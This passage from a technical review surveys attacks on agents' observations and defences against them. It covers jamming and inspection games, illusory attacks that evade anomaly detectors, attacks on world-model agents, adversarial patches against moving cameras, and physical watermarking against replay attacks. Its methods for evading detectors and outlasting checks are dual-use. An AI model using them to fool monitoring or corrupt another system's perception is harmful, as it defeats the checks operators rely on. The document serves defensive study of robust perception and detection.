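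A defender who could query all three of A, B and C would still know its state after losing one reading to jamming, because any two are enough to tell the four states apart. Falsified readings would be harder to deal with. If the attacker reversed one reading, the three together would fit none of the four states, so the defender would know that something was wrong but not which state it was in. If the attacker reversed two, the readings would match a different state, and the defender would not notice the attack.

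### Mistaking an attack for a fault

Kulkarni, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing*, used an earlier version of this game to study a defender whose only mistake is to take jamming for random equipment failure. The defender plans for every failure the attacker could cause, and it rejects a query if a single failed sensor could leave it unable to tell apart two states that need opposite actions.

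A random fault eventually clears, so a plan that keeps trying until a sensor works will succeed with probability one. An attacker who knows this can jam the sensor whenever the defender needs it. Kulkarni and colleagues compute the situations in which a naive defender, who assumes faults are random, believes it is certain to succeed. They then find which of these situations let the attacker guarantee that it never does. They call this the *cost of unawareness*.

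The four-state example has three such situations, each a combination of a true state and a belief. In all three, the attacker jams the same sensor at every step. The defender repeats the same action and query, and the game moves among the three situations forever. The defender never falls into a trap but never reaches the goal.

A defender that considered that it might be under attack could escape this fairly quickly. Suppose a random fault disables the sensor half the time, and the defender starts with a 1 per cent belief in persistent jamming. Random faults would produce ten failures in a row with a probability of only about 1 in 1,000, so seeing ten would raise that belief to 91 per cent. An attacker could jam less often, but the failures would then tend to come when a reading would have helped most. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest inferring the rule behind a series of failures and comparing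 it with the attack strategy their method predicts.

### How hard it is to compute the best defence

Both studies deal with small examples and attackers who only block readings. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked how hard it is in general to find the best attack and the best defence.

The attacker has the easier task. When the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary decision problem in which its actions are the alterations it can make. McMahan and colleagues show that the attacker can compute the best attack in polynomial time, so the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

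The defender has to choose a policy that does as well as possible against the attacker's best reply to it. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even a near-optimal policy is NP-hard when the attacker can alter observations, so no known method solves all such problems in polynomial time. The result also holds for policies that depend only on the current observation.

The proof starts from any POMDP in which each state produces one fixed observation. It then adds an attacker whose only option in each state is to display that observation. The best defence against this attacker is the best policy for the POMDP, and finding such policies was already known to be NP-hard. The defender's problem is therefore hard even when the attacker has no choices, because the difficulty comes from acting without seeing the true state.

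McMahan and colleagues also identify two cases in which a defender can compute its best policy in polynomial time. In both, the agent sees the state and the attacker cannot falsify what it sees, but the attacker may change the state itself or the agent's actions. The attacker may also change the rewards if they take only finitely many values.

- In the first case, the attacker simply wants to make the agent's reward as low as possible.
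- In the second, the attacker may have other aims, but the task has a fixed number of steps. The defender works backwards from the last step, finds the attacker's best reply to each possible action and picks the action that does best against it.

Because this attacker sees each action before replying, the defender gains nothing by randomising, unlike in the inspection game.

Neither case includes perturbed observations, and the model has no option to check. Adding that option would not make the general problem easier, because the penalty for checking might be too high for the agent to use it. But if the agent could read the true state at every step without penalty, altering its observations would achieve nothing, and the problem would become tractable. The hard cases are those in which the penalty is large enough that the agent has to ration clean readings.

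An agent may also be able to avoid the attacker. In an experiment by McMahan and colleagues, an agent crossed a 10-by-10 grid containing lava, and the attacker could act only in two unguarded areas. An agent that ignored the threat scored 3 without an attack and −100 when the attacker falsified its position. An agent using the best defence travelled between the two areas and still scored 3. If an agent knows where its observations are trustworthy, it can lose less reward by going there than by checking.

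### Corrupting the second source

An attacker who expects a check can attack the source the agent will consult. In the sensor game, for example, the defender could cope when only B or E was open to attack, but not when every sensor was.

In the inspection game, a corrupted check is one that misses the deception. Avenhaus shows, for arms control, that verification deters a violation only if the probability of missing it is below 1/(1 + d/b), where d is the violator's gain if the violation goes undetected and b is its loss if the violation is detected. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, that probability must be below 1/3.

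| Probability that a check misses a deception | Checking rate | Attack rate | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5/6 | 1/8 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The defender's loss rises slowly to 1.5 as the probability that the attacker can corrupt the second source approaches 1/3. It then jumps to about 4.3 because the attacker switches from occasional to constant deception. The check may therefore lose its deterrent effect entirely if the attacker can corrupt the second source even some of the time, although it still catches most deceptions.

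A defender that makes its test more sensitive misses fewer deceptions but raises more false alarms. Avenhaus describes an inspector who announces the false-alarm rate it will accept. A high enough rate deters violations, but every false alarm leaves both sides worse off.

### Provoking needless checks

An attacker could also use false alarms to waste the defender's resources. The following is reasoning from the small game, not an established result. Suppose that for every real deception, the attacker produces nine harmless oddities that look like one. If the defender checks all ten, it loses 10 points, as many as it would have lost to the deception. With more than nine decoys for each deception, checking loses more points than it saves, and the defender does better to let the deception through.

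Decoys help the attacker only if it loses little by planting them. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a false alarm hurts both the inspector and the inspected state, so the state has a reason to avoid provoking one. A hidden attacker may lose nothing from a false alarm. The defender can change this if its checks also trace the odd observation to its source and block that source, because the attacker would then risk losing its access each time it planted a decoy.

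### Waiting until the checks stop

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period. The inspected party sees each inspection, so it can count how many remain. The game ends if the inspector catches a violation.

Suppose the defender has one check for five steps, and the attacker gains 10 points from each success and loses 5 if the check exposes it. Under von Stengel's formulas, the defender checks at each of the first four steps with probability 2/11 and at the fifth with probability 3/11. An attacker who waits for the check and then deceives at every remaining step gains 2/11 × (40 + 30 + 20 + 10), or about 18 points on average, and no other strategy earns more against this schedule. If the attacker could not see the check, and the defender chose one of the five steps with equal probability, the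 attacker could gain at most 16 points on average.

The best schedule does not depend on how many deceptions the attacker plans or has already got away with. This helps the defender, who never learns about the deceptions it failed to check. Von Stengel proves that this independence holds only if the penalty for each deception is proportional to the gain it would have brought.

If the inspector can commit to the same schedule in advance, the inspected party will behave while any inspections remain, but can break the rules freely once they run out. A defender with a limited budget should therefore hide its checks if it can, or at least how many it has left.

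An attacker can also outwait a defender who learns from experience. McMahan and colleagues warn that an attacker may lie about its method to lure the defender into a policy that suits the attacker, and behaving well for a while could have the same effect. Suppose a defender estimates the attack rate from counts, starting with one imagined attack and one imagined honest reading, and checks only while the estimate is at least 10 per cent. After nine clean checks the estimate is 1/11, so the defender stops checking, and the attacker can deceive it at every later step. The defender cannot discover the deception if it doesn't see the results of its choices. Keeping up a minimum rate of random checks, however clean the record, would remove this opportunity.

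## Experiments with simulated reinforcement-learning agents

In the inspection game, a deception succeeds whenever the defender does not check. Simulations suggest that this assumption is realistic for simple control tasks, even when the agent has an attack detector. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues attacked agents in CartPole, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Pendulum (in which the agent swings a pendulum upright). They ran 200 episodes for each of five random seeds.

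Each agent trained for a million steps without an attack and was then frozen while attackers trained against it for four million steps. A standard attacker learned only to reduce the agent's reward, while an illusory attacker was also penalised for implausible readings. Both could change a reading by at most 0.2, on a scale where the largest reading is 1.

The detector had learned from unattacked runs how one reading normally follows another. It scored how unusual each step was, added up the scores and raised an alarm when the total passed a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 3 per cent of unattacked episodes caused a false alarm.

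| Task | Reward without attack | Reward under standard attack | Standard attacks detected | Reward under illusory attack | Illusory attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 95.6% | −261 | 1.6% |

The illusory attack, which stays hidden, did almost as much damage as the standard attack in CartPole and about 66 to 71 per cent as much in the other three tasks.

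To compare the attacks, the researchers counted any episode with an alarm as harmless, which left the standard attack with a score close to zero. This scoring assumes that the agent has a safe action available when the alarm sounds and enough time to take it. In CartPole, an attacked agent dropped the pole after about nine steps.

The learned attack never set off the alarm in HalfCheetah, which is odd because a perfect illusion should set it off as often as no attack does, in about 30 of the 1,000 episodes. The attack's readings must therefore have differed from normal ones, perhaps by being too regular. A detector that also reacted to unusually low scores might have detected the attack. The June 2023 preprint used a different detector, which flagged between 4 and 5 per cent of illusory episodes in HalfCheetah. The mirrored attack, which is a perfect illusion, set off the alarm in about 3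 per cent of episodes in every task, as expected from the theory, and still cut the reward to 30 in CartPole and 6 in HalfCheetah.

### Whether people notice

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people could detect the attacks. They recruited ten graduate-level students who did not know what the study was about. Each watched a video of the unattacked system, then judged whether each of 42 short clips showed the same system. The students called 81 per cent of the standard attacks suspicious, 32 per cent of the illusory attacks and 34 per cent of the unattacked clips.

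The study is very small. The published percentages correspond to 108 answers for each of these three kinds of clip, which matches nine participants rather than ten. On that count, the students suspected 35 illusory clips and 37 unattacked ones. Even if all the answers were independent, people could still suspect illusory attacks up to about 11 percentage points more often than unattacked clips. Answers from the same person are probably related, which makes the uncertainty larger.

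The clips were also short, at 100 frames for Pendulum and only 10 for CartPole, and the students were poor detectors, since they suspected a third of the genuine clips. The result is good evidence that standard attacks look wrong to untrained viewers, but much weaker evidence that illusory attacks would fool an operator who watched for longer or knew what to look for.

### Clean readings that the agent must learn to use

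In the CartPole test from the June 2023 preprint by Franzmeyer and colleagues, clean pole or cart readings helped only if they were informative and the agent had learned to rely on them. The researchers omit the test from the main text of the 2024 version, where they recommend better detectors and better-protected observation channels.

The ordinary agent's score of 9.8 with clean pole readings is no better than the 9 to 11 that ordinary agents scored in the 2024 experiments, where the attacker could alter all four readings. A normal CartPole controller bases each decision on all four readings. If the attacker makes the cart appear to be rushing towards the end of its track, the controller may push hard the other way and topple the pole, even though it receives the pole's exact angle.

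Even the agent that had trained against an attacker scored only 182 with clean pole readings, compared with 500 without an attack. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because an episode also ends if the cart runs off its track, and the pole readings do not show the cart's position. The score of 182 had a reported spread of 37 points either way.

In *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (2018), Havens, Jiang and Sarkar built an agent with one policy for normal conditions and another for attacks. A supervising program compared the agent's rewards with those expected from past experience, and switched policies when the two no longer matched. The attacker could not alter the rewards, so they served as the clean source of information.

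The researchers first tested a version in which the agent was told whether an attack was under way, to measure how much knowing this helps. Attacks were present half the time, and the researchers varied how long each spell lasted. The scores below are normalised so that an agent that never meets an attack gets about 1.

| Average length of a spell | Ordinary agent, during training with attacks | Informed agent, during training with attacks | Ordinary agent, tested without attacks | Informed agent, tested without attacks |
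|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 20 steps | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 5 steps | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 2 steps | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The informed agent gained most when attacks came in long spells. When the status changed every couple of steps, a single policy could learn to handle both conditions, and access to the status hardly helped during attacks. It still helped after attacks ended, because the informed agent kept what it learned under attack separate from its normal behaviour. Adding a check of attack status to an agent that is still learning may therefore help even when nobody is attacking.

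The agent wasn't told the status and had to work it out from its rewards. On an 11-by-11 grid where the attacker mirrored the agent's column, the agent needed about 50,000 actions to learn both when to switch and how to move under the mirroring. Havens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent detects attacks late, since it has to receive an unexpected reward first. The attacks in their main experiments were also crude, mostly random or constant shifts.

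Like the CartPole agents, this agent received clean information at every step without penalty. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent that is penalised for obtaining clean observations while an attacker alters its ordinary ones.

### Choosing probes against an opponent that hides its intent

The checkpoint experiment by Shen and How involves choice and penalties, but nobody alters the agent's observations. A person who may be harmless or hostile starts 12 units from a checkpoint. In each of ten rounds, the agent must choose one of three probes (a hand signal, a loudspeaker or a flare), and the person then stays put or moves one unit closer.

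| Probe | Penalty if the person is harmless | Probability that a harmless person stays put | Belief in hostility if the person moves closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signal | 0.1 | 60% | 71% |
| Loudspeaker | 0.3 | 75% | 80% |
| Flare | 0.7 | 90% | 91% |

The last column shows a calculation for an agent that initially considers the person equally likely to be hostile or harmless, and expects a hostile person to keep moving whatever the agent does. Against such a simple opponent, the agent has little reason to use the stronger probes. If the person keeps moving through three hand signals, the agent becomes 94 per cent confident that the person is hostile, for a total penalty of at most 0.3. But a hostile person who knows this can stop for hand signals and appear harmless.

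Shen and How therefore trained their agent to be hard to predict. In each round it received

−H(b) + r + 0.25 × H(π)

Here H(b) measures the agent's uncertainty about the person, r is the penalty from the table, written as a negative number, and H(π) measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of probe is. An agent trained this way never rules out a probe. If one probe is worth 0.25 less than another in the long run, the agent still chooses it 37 per cent as often as the better one. The researchers picked the weight of 0.25 because training was stable and the results were good. In the inspection game, by contrast, the right amount of randomness depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose.

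The experiment compared the agent with a planner that allowed for errors in its model of the opponent. The planner chose actions whose value would stay above a threshold with 95 per cent probability, and it always made the same choice in the same situation. Both faced two kinds of hostile opponent that had not appeared in training.

One opponent was a learning program that trained against the agent and could read the agent's current belief. Shen and How varied the weight this opponent gave to reaching the checkpoint and to thwarting the agent. Their agent did better than the planner at every setting, but only slightly.

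The other followed a fixed deceptive rule. After a hand signal or a loudspeaker call, it stopped if the agent's suspicion was above a certain level and otherwise moved closer. After a flare, it always moved closer. The planner used hand signals when its suspicion was low and the loudspeaker when it was higher, but never the flare, so the deceiver could keep the planner's suspicion down indefinitely. The randomising agent ended up much more certain than the planner did that the deceiver was hostile.

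Some of this advantage may come from the deceiver's design. It reveals itself whenever it meets a flare. A deceiver that also stopped for flares would be harder to expose, though each stop would delay it. For this opponent, the researchers report only how strongly the agent suspected hostile people. A full comparison would also need to show how often the agent fired flares at harmless people. Still, the planner's failure clearly shows how an opponent can exploit an agent that uses its checks predictably.

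### Agents with learned world models

Many newer agents use a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each camera image into an internal code and predicts how the code will change after each action. Some of these agents also have a memory that combines the current image with what came before. An isolated false image has less influence on such an agent, so attacks that work on simpler agents might fail.

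Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, tested DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this kind, against six attacks that make small changes to every pixel. Their version of the illusory attack reduced the agent's reward in a walking task from 952 to 795, and its Pong score from 21 to 16. These drops are small compared with the collapse in CartPole. But the researchers did not run a detector, so the experiment does not show how much damage an attack could do to DreamerV3 while staying hidden. They also ran only five episodes per attack.

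Their own attack did more damage, reducing the walking reward to 704 and the Pong score to 3. It works in three steps:

1. Before the attack, it computes 600 image changes that each lower the agent's own estimate of its future reward.
2. It extracts the 32 patterns that best summarise those changes.
3. During the attack, it alters each image using only a mixture of these patterns, and changes the mixture gradually from frame to frame.

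With 32 random patterns instead, the loss of reward in the walking task fell from 26 to 7 per cent. The agent's memory seems to reduce the effect of changes that point in unrelated directions, but it gives much less protection against changes that consistently point in the same direction.

Results with a fixed attack can also understate how vulnerable an agent is. *WMAttack* (2026) describes an automated search for the most damaging attack method and settings for each game. The attacks it found removed 97 per cent of DreamerV3's reward in the Atari games Bank Heist and Boxing, but none in Freeway.

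Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked four agents from the Dreamer family on 20 simulated tasks. They altered every image, only the images in the first or second half of an episode, or one image in every few. Early and frequent changes did the most harm, probably because an early error enters the agent's memory and affects later decisions even after the images are accurate again. An agent with few checks might therefore do best to use them early, as the robot with five choices did, but the benchmark included no checks, so it could not test this. Simple passive defences, such as compressing or smoothing the images, recovered little of the lost performance when the attacker took them into account.

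The closest recent parallel to the CartPole test is in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026). The attacker alters an image slightly so that the world model encodes it as a different state, and the agent then plans from the wrong state. Of the three agents the researchers attacked this way, Dino WM was the hardest to mislead. They think this is probably because only Dino WM also receives the true state from the simulator. However, they did not test it without that input, and the agents differ in other ways.

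Even with the true state, Dino WM planned about as badly as the other agents under a cruder attack that pushed the code as far as possible from the correct one. As in CartPole, the agent did not rely enough on the accurate information it had.

Rathbun and colleagues had more success with a passive defence. They retrained the encoder, the part of the model that produces the codes, so that an altered image would get the same code as the original. In one test, the attacker tried to make a world model prefer a plan suited to the false state over one suited to the true state.

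| Task | Attacks that succeeded, original encoder | Attacks that succeeded, retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 90% | 15% |
| CartPole | 63% | 13% |
| Walking | 77% | 7% |

The retrained encoder also restored nearly all of the planning performance of Dino WM and a similar agent. Retraining only the part of the model that predicts the next code helped little. The researchers prove that this is unavoidable, because no predictor can tell two states apart if the encoder gives them the same code.

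A good encoder may therefore make many checks unnecessary when the changes to an image are small. But the proof and the defence both assume that the altered image still shows the true state. If an attacker can replace the image with a genuine picture of another state, even a perfect encoder will encode it as that other state, and the agent will need another source of information to identify its true state.

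## Experiments with cameras that move to get a better view

An agent with a single camera may have no second source to consult, but it can look again from another viewpoint. Choosing the next viewpoint is an old problem in robotics. Yi et al. (2026), in *Viewpoint Matters*, trace active perception to Bajcsy and describe the traditional approach as picking the view with the largest expected information gain. Two studies, mostly by the same researchers at Tsinghua University, apply active perception to *adversarial patches*.

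An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a vision model misread what it sees. Someone can wear one on a pair of glasses to avoid being recognised, which is called dodging, or to pass as another person, which is called impersonation. A patch on a billboard can make a detector miss a car. To design the patch, the attacker looks for the pattern p that solves

max over p of Eₛ[ loss( f(A(o, p; s)), y ) ]

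Here, s is the camera's position, o is the image from that position without the patch, A adds the patch as it would appear from there, f is the vision model, and y is the correct answer. Averaging over many positions produces a patch that works from many angles.

The attacker adds something to the world but doesn't change the face behind the glasses that the agent needs to identify. The patch may be visible from every permitted position, so no view is guaranteed to be clean. The defender's advantage is that the camera can move after the attacker has printed the patch.

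### How much a patch loses when the camera moves

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how often real patches work from different views. They computed each patch for one view, attached it to an object such as a stop sign, a laptop or a book, and photographed it from many positions. They used seven scenes, with about 305 images of each. The table gives the percentage of images in which the model made the mistake the attacker wanted.

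| Distance | Viewing angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 m | 25% | 20% | not reported |

A steep viewing angle almost always defeated the patch at close range but did not help at all between 1 and 3 metres, although different objects may account for some of this difference. A fixed rule such as "look from the side" would therefore be unreliable.

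The benefit of several views also depends on whether the patch fails independently in each one. If a patch misled the model in a random 30 per cent of views, it would mislead the model in all of four views less than 1 per cent of the time. If the patch instead worked from every angle on 30 per cent of objects and from no angle on the rest, four views would be no better than one.

### Embodied Active Defense

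Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, built an agent, EAD for short, that chooses its own views. In the face recognition version, it works as follows:

1. The camera takes a picture, and a standard face recognition network turns it into 512 numbers that describe the face. Training leaves this network unchanged.
2. A second network, the perception model, combines these numbers with those from earlier pictures. It produces an updated belief about the face and a current answer.
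3. A third network, the policy model, reads the belief and decides how far to turn the camera horizontally and vertically.
4. The camera moves and the cycle repeats, up to four pictures in total.

The agent thus chooses where to look but not whether to, and it is not penalised for taking another picture. The designers also limited the camera to about 20° horizontally and 14° vertically. They explain in their later paper that such limits stop the agent from "cheating" by moving to where the patch is hidden. A real robot would have good reason to make that move, so in this respect the test is harder than many real situations.

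Training minimises the error of the agent's answers on images that may contain patches. The simulator is a neural network that can draw a face from any angle. Because it is differentiable, the training program can calculate how a slightly different camera angle would have changed the image and therefore the error. The program uses this calculation to adjust the policy directly, without trial and error.

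Wu and colleagues justify the method with information theory. They consider a loss that rewards the agent for matching each scene to the right label in a batch. They prove that reducing this loss raises a lower bound on the information the next picture oₜ provides about the answer y, given the previous belief bₜ₋₁:

I(oₜ; y | bₜ₋₁) = H(y | bₜ₋₁) − H(y | bₜ₋₁, oₜ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the trained policy would always pick the view that most reduces uncertainty about y at the next step. This criterion resembles the value of information, but it doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be.

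The theorem also has little bearing on a new attack, because its probabilities come from the training data, and a patch that was not in that data can leave the network confident and wrong. For face recognition, the researchers trained with a simpler, related loss instead.

The training patches were random noise, with each pixel's colour drawn independently. Computing a real adversarial patch for every training image would have taken much longer and might have taught the agent to resist only one kind of attack. Wu and colleagues argue that enough random patches would eventually include every possible adversarial patch. This is formally true, but a patch covering 10 per cent of their 112-by-112 images has about 1,250 pixels, so noise will practically never form the patterns that attackers compute. More plausibly, the noise teaches the agent that part of a face may carry no information.

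### Is it the choice of view that helps?

The researchers tested the agent on 100 pairs of faces with patches covering 8 per cent of the image. The table shows results for Face3DAdv, an attack that designs glasses to fool face recognition from any angle within 15° of the front. The first two passive defences try to find and remove the patch, and the third trains the recognition network on attacked images.

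| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Successful impersonations | Successful dodges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 89% | 98% |
| PatchZero | 85.9% | 27% | 20% |
| Segment and Complete | 80.6% | 22% | 86% |
| Adversarial training | 79.6% | 90% | 96% |
| EAD | 90.5% | 7% | 14% |

EAD did best in every column, but it saw four pictures while the other defences saw one. Testing whether choosing the views matters requires comparing EAD with an agent that gets extra views without choosing them. Wu and colleagues report such a comparison for impersonation. The figures for the simple patch with chosen views and no noise come from their later paper.

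| Agent | Simple patch succeeds | Face3DAdv patch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Random views, pooled by the standard network | 4% | 77% |
| Random views, combined by the perception model | 18% | 31% |
| Chosen views, no noise patches in training | 3% | 11% |
| Chosen views, noise patches in training (full EAD) | 4% | 7% |

Against a simple patch, pooling random views worked as well as the full EAD system. It also raised accuracy without an attack to 90.4 per cent, so almost none of EAD's improvement over a single view in that setting comes from choosing the views. Against Face3DAdv, random views helped little until a trained network combined them. Adding the policy that chooses views then reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31 to 11 per cent.

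That 20-point drop may overstate the value of choosing views. When the researchers added the policy, they also continued training the perception model, and the extra training alone could have improved it. In another comparison, they kept the trained networks and replaced only the policy with random movement. The random agent failed to counter the patch even with more views, but its perception model had been trained on views the policy picked, which put it at a disadvantage on random ones. A fairer test, which neither paper reports, would train a perception model for just as long on random views or on a fixed left-to-right sweep.

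EAD also helped with road scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, where the patches were on billboards. The strongest of three attacks reduced a detector's average precision, a score out of 100, from 46.6 to 30.6. EAD raised the score to 39.4, recovering about half of the loss, while the best passive defence raised it to 36.5.

### Rein-EAD

An agent that always picks the most informative next view can end up going back and forth between similar positions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, observed this in EAD and designed a successor, Rein-EAD, that plans over a longer sequence, with 16 steps in the face tests instead of 4. Its objective is to minimise

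loss(ŷ_H, y) + λH(ŷ_H)

where ŷ_H is the answer after the last step, H(ŷ_H) is the uncertainty of that answer and λ is a weight. They prove that a policy with the best total information gain learns at least as much as the greedy one. This follows almost directly from the definition, since no policy can beat the best one. Whether a trained network gets close to that policy is a matter for experiment.

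Rein-EAD learns by trial and error, so it does not need a differentiable simulator. If the agent received a reward only at the end, it would be hard to tell which movements had helped. It therefore gets a reward at each step:

rₜ = loss(ŷₜ₋₁, y) − γ × loss(ŷₜ, y)

Suppose the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 and then to 0.5, with γ at 0.95. The rewards are 2.0 − 1.425 = 0.575 and 1.5 − 0.475 = 1.025. Their discounted sum is about 1.55, which equals the first loss minus γ² times the last one. The intermediate losses cancel, so the agent gains nothing by making its answer worse and then improving it.

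Calculating this reward requires the correct answer, which is available during training. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent just for becoming less uncertain, which could encourage it to be confidently wrong. With that reward, Face3DAdv succeeded in 11.4 per cent of impersonations, compared with 7.4 per cent for the standard reward in the main results, a difference of only about four faces.

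The researchers also replaced the noise with patches computed in advance against the recognition network. Even so, Rein-EAD's longer sequence had no clear benefit over EAD on faces against Face3DAdv, the strongest standard attack. The figures for impersonation were 7.4 per cent for Rein-EAD and 7.2 per cent for EAD, and both were at about 14 per cent for dodging. Without an attack, Rein-EAD's accuracy was slightly lower than EAD's, at 89.0 per cent.

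The new training method allowed tests in more varied simulations. On 1,192 scanned objects from 176 categories, a patch designed to work from many angles fooled an undefended classifier 96 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the best passive defence and 4 per cent for Rein-EAD. Without an attack, Rein-EAD's accuracy was 88.9 per cent and the undefended classifier's was 88.2 per cent. In CARLA, with patches on the sides of cars, Rein-EAD's average precision stayed between 82 and 83 under all four attacks. PatchZero's was 76 against a noisy patch but 41 against one that looked like camouflage.

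These tests did not compare the agent's chosen views with random ones. The camera could swing up to 90° to either side of an object whose patch was on the front, so almost any large movement might have helped. The agent still failed in some cases. For example, it kept calling a green doll broccoli when a patch covered the doll's face, because the other views did not make up for the missing features.

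### What the extra views cost

Training took 175 GPU-hours for EAD and 188 for Rein-EAD. PatchZero and Segment and Complete needed 104, and adversarial training needed 376. The reported running time is 11.5 milliseconds for either agent, about the same as PatchZero's. Yang and colleagues break this down into one pass through each network, which suggests the figure covers a single view. If so, sixteen views would take nearly 0.2 seconds of computing.

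Moving a real camera could take much longer, and neither study measured that time. EAD's accuracy without an attack also began to fall when it took more than four views, the number it had trained with.

### Attackers who know the camera will move

Both papers include adaptive attackers, who use their knowledge of the agent's networks to design the patch. One optimises the patch over random camera movements. Another tries to distort the agent's belief. A third tries to disable the check by making the policy keep the camera still. The most complete attack traces the patch's effect through all four of EAD's steps, including its effect on where the camera moves. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

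| Attack | EAD, impersonation | EAD, dodging | Rein-EAD, impersonation | Rein-EAD, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Face3DAdv | 7.2 | 13.7 | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| Random camera movements | 8.3 | 22.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| Distort the belief | 1.0 | 10.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Keep the camera still | 9.4 | 16.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| All four steps | 7.3 | 15.8 | not run | not run |

All three adaptive attacks on Rein-EAD did worse than standard Face3DAdv, even though an attacker who knows more should never do worse, because it can always use the standard patch. The search for a good patch probably failed, so the attacks' poor results are weak evidence of robustness. Wu and colleagues suggest that numerical problems limited the four-step attack. That attack needed a special technique to fit into a graphics card's memory, and they could not extend it to Rein-EAD's 16 steps.

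Attacks succeeded more often in other tests. On the scanned objects, an adaptive attack succeeded against Rein-EAD 29 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the best passive defence. When the glasses covered 12 per cent of the image instead of 8, dodging attacks using standard Face3DAdv succeeded against both EAD and Rein-EAD about a third of the time.

### Towards real robots

No one appears to have published an independent replication of either system. *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, a 2025 survey, contrasts EAD's active defence with earlier passive ones but does not test it. All the experiments took place in simulation. In the face tests, a generator built each three-dimensional head from a single photograph, so the side views were estimates. The tests therefore cannot show how much a second look at a real face would add.

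Patch designers are meanwhile trying to fix the weakness that these defences exploit, which is that a patch can stop working when the viewing angle changes. *AngleRoCL* (2025) describes a way to make image generators produce patches that work across viewing angles, and reports success in physical tests. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) computed a texture for a whole object instead of a flat patch. They tested it on a robot arm with a camera on its wrist, which was supposed to reach for a soup can. Seen from nearly straight on, a flat patch drew the arm towards it in 73 per cent of runs, and a textured object did so in 78 per cent. At angles above 70°, the flat patch succeeded in 11 per cent of runs and the textured object in 34 per cent.

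The researchers then printed the textures and tested them on a real robot. In four sets of 30 trials, the object attracted the arm between 50 and 73 per cent of the time. The camera moved throughout, so new views alone did not protect the robot. Its policy chose each action from the current image and did not move the robot to check anything.

The attack also affected what the robot saw, because its camera kept the textured object in sight as the arm approached it. In simulation, when Lee and colleagues designed a texture that only disrupted the robot's movements, the robot failed in 15 per cent of runs instead of 82, because it recovered once the object was out of view.

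*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) describes a defence that does use the changing views. It alters small regions of the image, uses the response of the robot's own network to find and treat the patch, and checks the treatment again as the robot moves. On one set of simulated tasks, this raised the success rate under attack from 0 to 70 per cent. The new views come from the robot's work on its task, so this defence is closer to a passive one than to EAD.

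An attacker who can steer the camera is especially dangerous to an agent that relies on moving it. The attack on EAD's policy only tried to hold the camera still. The four-step attack could in principle have steered the camera to the angles where the patch works best, but neither paper reports an attack designed to do that.

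## Control systems: active probing in tests and cross-checks in service

Engineers who protect motors, robots and factory machines often test the sensor they already have, rather than taking a second reading from a new position as a moving camera does. They disturb the machine in a way an attacker cannot predict and check whether the sensor's readings show the expected physical response.

### A secret disturbance in the control signal

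The method began as a defence against the *replay attack*, in which an intruder records a sensor's readings while a machine runs normally, then feeds the recording to the controller while disrupting the machine's operation. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares this with intruders who record security footage and replay it during their attack.

Once a machine has settled into steady operation, recorded readings have the same statistics as live ones. Replaying old readings is therefore close to a perfect illusory attack, and the attacker does not need a model of the machine. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, note that for many systems a standard anomaly detector becomes useless shortly after the replay begins.

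In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence against replayed sensor readings that engineers call *physical watermarking*. The controller adds a small secret random number to every command. This helps it detect a recording, which contains the machine's response to old numbers instead of the latest ones.

The detector of Liu and colleagues splits each reading y into two parts. One part, m, is the response to the watermark, which the controller can calculate because it knows the numbers it added. The other part is ordinary variation, with variance W. Let U be the variance that the watermark adds to the reading. A live reading is centred on m with variance W. A replayed one has nothing to do with m, so it is centred on zero with variance W + U. With a single sensor, the detector raises an alarm when

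(y − m)² / W − y² / (W + U) > threshold

The first term is large when the reading is far from the response the controller predicts, and the second is large when the reading would be unusual even for a recording. No other test of a single reading detects more replays at the same false-alarm rate.

During a replay, each reading provides U/W − ½ log(1 + U/W) nats of evidence on average. The table shows this formula applied to a machine whose response to each number lasts only one reading.

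| Variance added by the watermark, relative to ordinary variance | Evidence per replayed reading | Readings needed to favour an attack by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 nats | about 57 |
| 50% | 0.30 nats | about 10 |
| 100% | 0.65 nats | about 5 |

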